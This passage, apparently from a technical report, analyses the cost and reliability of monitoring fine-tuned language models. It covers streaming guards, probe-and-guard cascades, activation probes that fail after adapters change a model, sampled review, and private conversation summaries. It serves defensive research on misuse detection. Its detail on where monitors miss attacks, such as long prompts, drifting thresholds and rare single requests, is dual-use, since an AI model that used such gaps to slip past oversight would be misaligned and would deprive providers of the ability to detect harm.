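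SentGuard took an average of 36 milliseconds per check, and the average response had 160 tokens in 16 short sentences or fragments. At 50 tokens a second, the first and third methods both take 3.24 seconds, and pausing takes 3.78. But the user sees nothing for 3.24 seconds under the first method, while the third can show the opening sentence after about a quarter of a second. At 300 tokens a second, pausing would roughly double the response time, from 0.53 to 1.11 seconds. Of these times, only the 36 milliseconds was measured, and the rest were calculated from the formulas.

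Other guards check every token. They differ in how directly their developers measured the delay:

| Guard | Result | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *ADTGuard* (2026) | Adds about 2.3 ms per output token on Qwen3-8B | Whole requests with and without the guard, excluding network time |
| *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) | 22.2 ms per step for one response, 23.7 ms for 64 at once | The guard alone, on one otherwise idle H100 GPU |
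| Guards tested in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) | All keep pace on average with 8B and 70B Llama 3 models | Guard and model speeds, as averages over 1,024 tokens |

ADTGuard's figure is the easiest to use because it hardly changed as prompts grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens. It implies an extra 2.4 seconds on a 1,024-token response. HaloGuard 2.0 runs alongside the main model, so it causes a delay only when its own step takes longer than the model's. It adds no delay if the model takes 30 milliseconds per token, but if the model takes 15, the guard falls 8.7 milliseconds further behind with each token and adds over four seconds to a 500-token response. A guard that causes no delay on a slow, crowded server may therefore slow responses on a fast one.

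These averages come from controlled tests, and customers will also notice the slowest cases. *Protect* (2025) gives instruction length as the main reason several open models differ in speed, because longer instructions take longer to read. Protect, a guard for business use, issues its decision before its explanation, so the provider can act on the decision while the guard is still writing the explanation for the audit log. This shortens the wait, but the provider still pays for the explanation.

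Checking during generation also creates a safety risk, because users see text before the guard has checked the whole response. Sharma and colleagues looked at where their classifier would have stopped responses to about 10,000 attacks, and in 1.17% of them the text before that point was harmful. During an earlier trial, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, so the connection between the guard and the server needs testing too.

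### Who pays for low-traffic adapters?

Most adapters on a large platform get very little use. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of October 2025 traffic at a business they call Company X, which had over a thousand adapters in service. Five of them received more than 70% of the requests, and the rest shared 27.6%.

On a hypothetical platform with those shares, 1,000 adapters and 10 million requests a month, each of the top five adapters would get about 1.4 million requests and each of the others about 2,800. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, giving every adapter its own monitor on its own GPU would cost a tenth of a cent per request for a top-five adapter and about 53 cents per request for one of the others. At that price, few of the less-used adapters would be worth serving.

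A shared guard removes most of this difference. On one H100, HaloGuard 2.0 processed 2,705 response tokens a second across 64 responses, so a 500-token response would take less than a fifth of a second and cost about a hundredth of a cent. If the GPU were idle 90% of the time, the cost would rise to about a tenth of a cent.

A separate threshold for each adapter is affordable if software can set it. Generating and checking 10,000 test responses for one adapter would take about two GPU-hours, or $4. But if a specialist earning $50 an hour spent 20 hours writing prompts and judging answers, the $1,000 cost would add 36 cents to each request a small adapter received in the first month. Continuous human review would add more. Although low traffic isn't evidence of low risk, the provider will probably give its largest customers individual attention and use general settings for everyone else.

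How the provider charges for monitoring affects which customers stay. If it includes monitoring in the price per token, the five customers with the busiest adapters pay for more than 70% of it and subsidise tests on hundreds of other adapters. Those five also have the most to gain from moving to a cheaper host. If the provider charges a fixed fee for each adapter instead, small customers pay for their own tests, and some may prefer to download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's monitoring.

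## Can cascades and activation probes make full coverage affordable?

A provider can check every request with a cascade, in which a cheap check runs first and passes only suspicious-looking requests to a full guard model. The cheapest first check is an activation probe, a small classifier that works on numbers the served model has already computed. On an ordinary model, the probe and guard together seem to cost about 1% as much as serving the traffic. Fine-tuned models are harder to cover this way because an adapter changes the numbers the probe depends on.

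### How a cascade works

1. The provider runs the first check on every exchange and gets a suspicion score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the exchange goes ahead with no further check.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the provider runs a second, more expensive check on the same text.
4. The provider blocks or flags the exchange only if the second check also finds a problem.

If c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second and p the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost per request is:

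c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the first check costs 0.1% as much as serving a request, the second costs 25%, and 5% of traffic reaches the second check. The cascade then costs 0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35% of the serving cost. Running the second check on everything would cost 25%.

Nearly all of the 1.35% comes from the second check, so the cost depends mainly on p. Fine-tuning can raise p, either because the customer's subject matter resembles misuse or because the adapter has changed the model. If 20% of an adapter's traffic looks suspicious, the cost rises to 5.1%, which is still about a fifth of the cost of running the guard on everything. But if a base-model update raised p to 20% on every adapter at once, the provider would need four times as many GPUs for the second check.

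The cascade also loses some recall, because it catches a harmful request only if both checks flag it. If the first check has 95% recall and the second 90%, and their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of harmful requests. If the errors are correlated, recall can range from 85%, when the checks never miss the same request, to 90%, when the second misses everything the first does.

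False positives become rarer for the same reason. In a million harmless requests, a first check that flags 5% sends 50,000 to the guard. If the guard alone would wrongly flag 0.1% of the million, the cascade blocks at most 1,000. The first check can therefore be inaccurate, as long as most of its errors are false positives.

If too much of an adapter's traffic passes the first check, a provider could limit the cost by raising that check's threshold until only 5% goes on to the next one. As with the hospital poisons unit's threshold, this lowers recall if the adapter has raised scores only for harmless traffic. In the example above, if scores follow a bell curve, cutting the rate from 20% to 5% would lower the first check's recall from 95% to 80% and the cascade's to 72%.

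### What an activation probe computes

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A simple probe turns the activations at one layer into a score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The term w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

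To train the probe, the provider runs the model on a few thousand labelled examples and saves the activations. It then adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The served model's weights do not change.

A probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes h. With 4,096 activations per token, a single-layer probe needs about 8,200 operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic estimate about 377,000 for a probe that reads 46 layers of the same size. A separate guard with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many as the 46-layer probe. The 0.1% assumed above for the first check is therefore more than a probe needs.

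The provider also has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a request. It can average them, take the highest, or take the highest average over a short window of neighbouring tokens. It can also keep a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens, or train the probe to give some tokens more weight than others (an attention probe). The choice matters a great deal for long inputs.

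### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues first tried a cascade without probes, using language models for both checks. The first model was about a third of the size of the second. It sent roughly 10% of traffic to the second and accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than running their earlier single guard on all traffic, but switching to a newer model for the second check had produced a threefold saving by itself. With a language model as the first check, c₁ is too large for the cascade to become very cheap.

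Cunningham and colleagues then trained a probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels described whole exchanges, but the probe had to score each token for harm so that it could stop a response midway. If a harmful answer opened with two harmless sentences, ordinary training would teach the probe to give those sentences high scores too. To avoid this, they gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token wouldn't be enough to flag a response.

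On about 7,000 exchanges from attack testing, this probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers, which would be a nuisance when monitoring a pharmaceutical company's adapter.

In the final version, the probe checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a guard built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results, using the totals before the sigmoid:

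final total = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × guard

If the probe gives 4 and the guard gives −2, the combined score is 1.3, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a negative guard score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' predictions did with each other. Averaging benefits from this lower correlation, whereas a cascade that requires both checks to agree would lose some recall because of it.

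The system ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system cost about one-fortieth as much as the single guard. If that guard cost roughly 36% of serving, as estimated earlier, the new system costs about 0.9%. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, while the cascade without probes had a refusal rate of 0.036%, so the saving did not come with fewer refusals.

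These results cover one subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on a model that no customer had fine-tuned. A provider that also wants to catch fraud, harassment and hacking needs more probes. The probes cost almost nothing, but if ten of them each passed on a different 5% of traffic, half of all traffic would go to the guard. The cost in the earlier example would then rise from 1.35% to about 12.6%. To keep p at 5%, each probe could pass on only 0.5% of traffic.

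### Unfamiliar and very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in some Gemini products. Their two-threshold cascade accepts requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model.

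The table compares three of their monitors, which checked prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The windowed probe, the design they chose for further study, takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Input | Simple averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
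| Ordinary very long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attack requests, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt because a few hundred suspicious tokens barely affect the average of 900,000. Taking the highest single score can instead flag too many harmless prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a falsely high score, only about 1% of 1,000-token prompts will contain one, but almost every million-token prompt will. One probe that used this rule flagged 44% of ordinary very long prompts. The window is a compromise between averaging and taking the highest score. Training directly on long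 prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The windowed probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions (third row), almost ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. A security company's staff ask such questions all day, so p would be high on the company's adapter even if fine-tuning had not changed the activations.

Combining the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of cases were sent to Flash. But the error bars overlap at most settings, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

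*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for probes used alone. Its probes were trained on Llama 3.3 70B, using artificial examples from GPT-4o, to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a 1% false positive rate on realistic data, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, though the probe used about a million times less computation. Recall improved substantially at false positive rates of 20–40%, which are acceptable for a first check but too high for a final one. Sending that much traffic to the 25% guard would cost 5–10% as much as serving the model.

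Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when the researchers removed "emergency". A request that described money laundering as "responsible" could get a low score. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probe noticeably, and with more, it outperformed the best prompted language model. A provider cannot collect such examples under zero data retention unless the customer agrees.

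McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with language models, using the language model to check the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median. That suits their test data, where half the cases were high-stakes. In real traffic with one harmful request in ten thousand, requests near the median are clearly harmless, so the same rule would waste the second check on them. A provider should use its own test data to choose which range of scores gets a second check.

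### Does a base-model probe still work after fine-tuning?

When an adapter changes the activations from h to h′, the probe's total changes by w·(h′ − h). If the change is at right angles to w, the score stays the same. If every score rises by the same amount, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless ones cross the threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests become mixed, no new threshold can restore the probe's accuracy.

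Researchers usually measure the ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A small drop in AUC can greatly reduce recall at a low false positive rate. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false positive rate is 50% with an AUC of 0.95, 30% with 0.90 and 6% with 0.70.

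Several studies found that the ranking survives. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. He then applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to its reasoning version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. The direction in the activations that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The probes seem to have been largely unaffected by the directions in which the activations moved.

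Probes for other subjects have also transferred. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a truthfulness probe trained on a base Mistral model was 95.82% accurate on statements about cities when applied to the chat version, compared with 95.90% for a probe trained on the chat version. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that identify a text's authorship transferred with little loss, at least when they read activations from the text itself.

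The most direct test of adapters is less encouraging. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then attached rank-16 LoRA adapters for general instructions, safety behaviour and the removal of personal information. The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the 720 combinations of model, adapter, probe and layer. In about 14% of combinations, it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

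The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across the updates Duan tested, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe related to refusals. These shares include updates that only compressed the model and rarely harmed the probes, so the figures for adapters alone must be higher. In a smaller check, AUC fell by 0.03 for probes that read prompts and by 0.08 for those that read responses, which is a problem for a provider that wants to monitor a fine-tuned model's responses.

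AUC can also stay almost constant while a probe's false positive rate rises sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed when they replaced the model with a later version. In 18 main comparisons, AUC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. An increase that large would raise the cost of the cascade above from about 0.35% of serving cost to almost 3.9%.

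In one comparison, when Mistral 7B Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe instead flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but its recall also fell from 74% to 37%. A provider would probably notice the higher bill when a probe flags more harmless prompts. Here the bill falls, so the provider could easily mistake the failure for an improvement.

Most of the large increases came when a base model was trained into a chat model. But customers often fine-tune a model that is already a chat model, and in four further training steps on such models, the false positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA and found that safety-related training data changed the rate more than general data did.

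These results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos measured ranking, while Shire and Kim also measured performance at a fixed threshold, and a probe could rank well but still fail at that threshold. Duan found damage to the ranking, but his probes read only the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight and Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt or the user's message. This may explain part of the difference, because the model prepares its answer at the last token, and fine-tuning is designed to change that answer. *Represented but misread* offers some support for this explanation. In four of six model families, on at least one set of texts, even probes trained on the post-trained model itself read authorship at the last position less well than base-model probes read it in the base model.

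The evidence is too limited to say how often a probe would fail on a commercial platform. Only Duan's study and part of Shire and Kim's use LoRA adapters, and those adapters were trained on public datasets with models of at most 7 billion weights. None of these studies tests an adapter trained on claims letters or patient records, or hundreds of customers' adapters on one base model. A provider should therefore assume that a base-model probe needs testing on each new adapter.

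### Three remedies

A provider can train a new probe for each adapter. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still in the activations. The provider can use the same labelled prompts for every adapter and doesn't need the customer's data. The model only has to process these prompts, not generate responses. Running 4,000 prompts of 500 tokens each through 2,000 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly 100 GPU-hours on an A100 at half its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is about 10 cents per adapter.

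A provider can also update a probe without labels. It runs the same prompts with the adapter on and off, then fits a matrix M that maps the new activations approximately back to the old ones. This method, called realignment, met Duan's criterion in all 111 cases that needed repair. It adds no computation per token, because the provider can fold M into the probe's weights: w·(Mh′) equals (Mᵀw)·h′. However, Duan judged the repairs by AUC. When Shire and Kim tried a common version of realignment, the false positive rate remained too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every group they tested.

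Recalibration is simpler. The provider keeps the probe, runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new adapter and moves the threshold until the probe flags the intended share. With 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where they report recalibration. The provider has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, since even a few harmful ones can push the threshold too high.

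Setting a loose first threshold takes fewer harmless prompts than setting a strict final one. With a threshold that 5% of harmless prompts exceed, about 50 of 1,000 should score above it, so chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The 0.1% threshold in the previous section needed about 10,000 prompts.

The provider can also use the mean and spread of the scores to estimate whether a threshold's flag rate on harmless prompts has changed. Suppose these prompts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If the new adapter raises the average to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the same threshold would flag about 4.8%, assuming a normal distribution. Shire and Kim tested an alarm that goes off when this estimate doubles or halves. In their first set of models, it caught 92% of the damaging changes, compared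 with 2% for a rule based on AUC, and didn't go off for 90% of the other changes.

Recalibrating a probe cannot restore a lost ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. If the probe's AUC has fallen to 0.70, it will still catch only about 6% of harmful requests once its false positive rate is back at 1%.

A text-based guard outside the fine-tuned model avoids the problem, because the adapter doesn't change the guard's weights or activations. It can still misclassify specialised language, and it costs more. Putting it second in the cascade doesn't make up for a broken probe, since it receives only what the probe flags. For an adapter whose probe has failed, the provider would have to use a small text model as the first check. Anthropic's cascade of two text models cost about eight times as much as its version with a probe. On the earlier estimate, that would be roughly 7% of the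 cost of serving.

| Remedy | What the provider needs | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe for each adapter | Labelled prompts, a short run per version, a new threshold | Ranking, in most cases tested | The prompts may not resemble the customer's work |
| Recalibration | About 1,000 harmless prompts | False positive rate | Recall stays low if the ranking has changed |
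| Text guard as first check | Computing power for every request | Removes the dependence on activations | Errors on specialised language; higher cost |

A sensible provider would start with the cheapest test, which is to run stored harmless and harmful prompts through the adapter each time a customer deploys a new version. This shows whether the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones and whether its threshold still separates them. If the ranking has held, the provider recalibrates the threshold. If not, it trains a new probe, and if the new probe also fails, it uses the text guard for that adapter.

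It could also prevent the problem by letting adapters change only the later layers of the model. Activations in the earlier layers would then be identical to the base model's for the same text, so a probe placed there would work exactly as before. But the customer might get a worse model, and early layers may hold less of the information the probe needs. None of the studies above tests this arrangement.

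### Probes under zero data retention

Both parts of a cascade, the probe and the guard, can run while the request is still in memory. The probe needs the activations of the current token and, if it uses a moving average, one number from the previous token. The guard needs the text of a suspicious exchange for perhaps a second. When the response is complete, the provider can discard the text and activations and keep only the safety signal the contract allows. It should not save activations for later training, because they are also derived from customer content.

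Harmful requests are normally so rare that p, the share of an adapter's traffic that reaches the guard, almost equals the probe's false positive rate on that customer's real requests. By tracking p for each adapter, the provider could therefore detect a jump in that rate from 5% to 20%, even though its stored prompts contain nothing like the customer's work. It can't measure recall this way, because p may be the same whether the probe has stopped recognising harmful requests or the customer isn't sending any.

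A cascade also does not by itself link separate sessions. If an adapter deployed in January breaks the probe and the provider only discovers this in March, the provider cannot recheck the traffic the probe let through.

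## How much can a provider learn by reviewing only a sample?

To find out how many harmful requests a cascade missed, a provider needs a person or a more capable model to read some of the traffic that the cascade let through, because its flags don't cover that traffic. Reading all of it would cost too much, so the provider takes a sample. Even a small sample can reveal a frequent fault, but it will almost always miss a single serious act.

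### The chance of catching anything

Suppose the provider picks each request for review with probability s, and the review has recall r. It then catches any particular harmful request with probability s × r. If there are n harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − sr)ⁿ

With a 1% sample and 80% recall, the chance of catching any given harmful request, sr, is 0.8%. The provider has about an 8% chance of catching at least one of 10 harmful requests and a 55% chance with 100. It needs about 375 harmful requests for a 95% chance. If an end user asks for help with a weapon only once, the provider has a 0.8% chance of catching that request. Reviewing half of all traffic would raise the chance only to 40%.

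The formula assumes the provider picks requests independently. If it instead picks 1% of end users and reads everything they send, its chance of catching one person's 100 harmful requests is at most 1%. But a reviewer who sees that person's requests sees them together, and may recognise a harmful project split across them.

Sampling works much better for measuring how often an adapter goes wrong. If 2% of an adapter's responses are faulty, a sample of 1,000 will usually measure that rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, whether the adapter handles 100,000 requests a month or 10 million. If a new version raises the rate to 5%, the expected number of faults in the sample rises from 20 to 50, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. If a sample of 1,000 contains no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

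### What human reviewers can handle

Reviewers find far more misuse in flagged requests than in random ones, but most flags are still false, as in the earlier examples. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier with 80% recall flags 80 of the 100 harmful requests. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

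If a reviewer takes three minutes per flag, reading every flag takes about 500 hours a day, or 72 people reading for seven hours each. At $30 an hour, that costs about $15,000 a day, or $190 for each harmful request found. A provider with four reviewers could read about 560 flags a day and would find four or five of the 100 harmful requests. If the same four people read random requests instead, they would find one harmful request about every six months.

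A language model can do most of this reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Using a language model instead of human reviewers cut the cost of labelling by about 95%. Human reviewers still check a random part of the sample.

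A cheap labeller is still unreliable for very rare events. If θ is the true rate of harmful requests and f is the labeller's false positive rate, the measured rate is:

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

In the example above, the measured rate is 0.1008%, about 100 times the true rate of 0.001%. The provider can correct this with (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f), but only if it knows f very precisely. If f is really 0.11% and the provider believes it is 0.10%, the corrected estimate is more than 13 times the true rate.

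*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids this problem by treating flagged and unflagged records separately. The researchers applied the correction only to the flagged records, where positives were common enough for it to work, and used a large random sample of the unflagged records to estimate how many cases their software had missed.

A provider could copy this design, but it would learn little about very rare misuse. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests from one day and find nothing harmful, the classifier could still have missed up to about 3,000 harmful requests that day. It caught 80, so its recall could be anywhere from under 3% to 100%.

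### Which requests to sample

Under uniform sampling, every request has the same chance of review, so most reviews go to the busiest adapters. The earlier hypothetical platform had 1,000 adapters and 10 million requests a month, with about 1.4 million requests going to each of the top five adapters and about 2,800 to each of the others. If the provider can review 10,000 requests a month, a uniform sample includes about 1,400 from each of the top five and about three from each of the others. By chance, about 60 adapters get no review that month.

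The provider could instead review five requests from every adapter and divide the other 5,000 reviews among adapters in proportion to traffic. Each small adapter would then get about six reviews and each large one about 730. A plain average would be misleading because small adapters would make up 64% of the sample but only 28% of the traffic. If 2% of small adapters' responses and 0.5% of large adapters' responses are faulty, the true overall fault rate is 0.9%, but the plain average would be about 1.5%.

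To remove this bias, the provider gives each sampled request a weight equal to 1 divided by its probability of selection:

estimated fault rate = total weight of faulty sampled requests ÷ total weight of all sampled requests

The provider weights each sampled request by the number of requests it represents, which is about 430 for a small adapter and about 2,000 for a large one. With these weights, the expected result is again close to 0.9%.

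The minimum ensures that someone looks at every adapter, but six reviews are too few to judge one. A fault that affects 10% of responses would not appear in any of the six about 53% of the time. The provider can combine several months of reviews if the adapter hasn't changed.

The provider can also concentrate on new and recently changed adapters, since a model's behaviour is most likely to change when it is fine-tuned. If the provider reviews 200 responses after each deployment with 80% recall, it has a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of the adapter's responses. At 25 deployments a month, these reviews would use half the review budget. This approach would do little to catch a customer that deploys an adapter for one purpose and starts using it for another six months later.

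Another option is to sample more heavily where an automated risk score is high. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, and also give more weight to content that more people see. For a provider that counts every request equally, their rule would be:

probability of selection is proportional to score^γ + ε

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample follows the scores. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring request some chance of selection. Without it, the provider could never find harmful requests that the scoring model rated at zero. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as when they sampled by views alone.

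Sampling that follows the scores too closely makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, setting γ to 1 narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring the scores, but setting it to 4 made the margin 2.9 times as wide as at 1. The margin widens because a few sampled items have very large weights. A harmful request that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection counts as 100,000 harmful requests.

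Weighted estimates remain usable when the scores become less accurate, as can happen when fine-tuning disturbs an activation probe. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the simulated scores, the margin of error grew by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Weighted estimates can still require many labels in practice. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area to detect a week-to-week relative change of 5–6.5%.

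### Sampling under zero data retention

Any sample the provider stores for later review, however small, is retained customer content. Keeping 1% of an insurer's claims letters for a month breaks a ZDR promise for those letters. The provider can avoid or limit that storage in several ways.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still review a sample if it does so immediately, in memory. As requests arrive, software randomly selects some for the expensive guard model, including some in which the cheaper check found nothing. The provider then discards the text and keeps only the verdict and the probability of selection, which are all it needs for a weighted estimate. Without the text, nobody can check the verdict afterward. Pinterest, by contrast, repeats the labelling on the same items when its figures jump unexpectedly, and has experts examine those with the most influence on the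 result.

Some customers may agree to share samples. ZDR customers can send OpenAI material for an appeal, but they select it themselves, so it isn't a random sample. For a fair estimate, software would have to choose requests at random and the customer would have to supply every request chosen. If the customer withheld five of the 100 chosen requests, all five could be harmful, so the provider's estimate could be up to five percentage points too low.

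The provider can also send the adapter synthetic test prompts, as in the behaviour tests described earlier, including as many harmful requests as it likes. With 1,000 harmful requests, it can measure a refusal rate of 90% to within about two percentage points. If 1 in 100,000 real requests were harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful requests from real traffic would take about 100 million requests.

Two versions of an adapter are easier to compare when the provider tests both on the same prompts. Suppose the old version refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts and the new version refuses 870. If the provider used different prompts for each version, the typical chance error in the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the three-point fall might be luck. If it used the same prompts and only 50 answers changed, 40 from refusal to compliance and 10 the other way, the error would be about 0.7 points, and the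 fall would be hard to dismiss as luck.

Synthetic prompts show how the adapter responds to harmful requests, but not whether users make them. To find faults that appear only with the customer's standing instructions, the provider could ask for a copy of those instructions or let the customer run the tests with them. The provider should discard the adapter's responses after scoring them because they may contain training records.

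A provider could also store a sample that only software can read. Under Private Retention, which keeps content in encrypted logs, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. OpenAI states this in its rules for the Decisions endpoint, which follow the same Private Retention policy as Responses, an endpoint that serves fine-tuned models. A stored sample would let OpenAI run a new classifier on old traffic, which it cannot do under Zero Data Retention (ZDR).

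| Method | Customer content the provider keeps | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check in memory | None | How often the guard flags real traffic | Nobody can recheck a verdict |
| Samples shared by the customer | Whatever the customer agrees to | Faults in real exchanges, as judged by people | The customer may withhold the worst cases |
| Synthetic test prompts | None, if it discards the responses | How the adapter answers chosen requests | No information about real use |
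| Sample under Private Retention | Encrypted samples and flagged content | Patterns in real traffic, including with newer software | People cannot normally read the doubtful cases |

### Clio and private summaries

A provider can also have software summarise a large set of conversations, so that staff see patterns without reading the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an early system of this kind at Anthropic. It works as follows:

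1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts one of these descriptions, usually the topic, into an embedding and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

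To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another language model removes summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. But these protections depend on language models following instructions and come with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layered protections of this kind can still leak private information.

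Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In this mode, Clio exposed a network of accounts that were generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. This is not evidence that Clio's more private mode would have caught the same accounts.

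Clio also provides little evidence about business adapters. The 2024 results exclude business customers, and safety investigations exclude trusted organisations with ZDR. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude usage through the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, that project included no Team, Enterprise or API conversations.

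Newer systems use differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the published result. For any possible result:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If δ is negligible, an ε of 0.1 means that adding a conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With an ε of 5, adding a conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

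*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to conversation summaries. It clusters conversations with a differentially private method, adds random noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another language model writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords alone. Because this second model never receives the conversations, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on it to leave out private details.

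Urania's privacy protection makes its summaries less detailed. At the weakest privacy setting, the summaries covered 72.3% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection. At the strictest, they covered only 7.8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting has a total ε of about 5, counting the step that builds the keyword list. Language model judges preferred the private summaries 62–70% of the time, but when they scored private and non-private summaries separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

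*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve more detail by starting with the analyst's questions. It turns the questions into categories, sorts each conversation into them, and releases an artificial table with approximately the same statistics as the real one. With ε at 1, an AI agent using SHIP's table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a set of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed for such questions, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP performed poorly at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation, which could matter for finding harmful projects that develop step by step.

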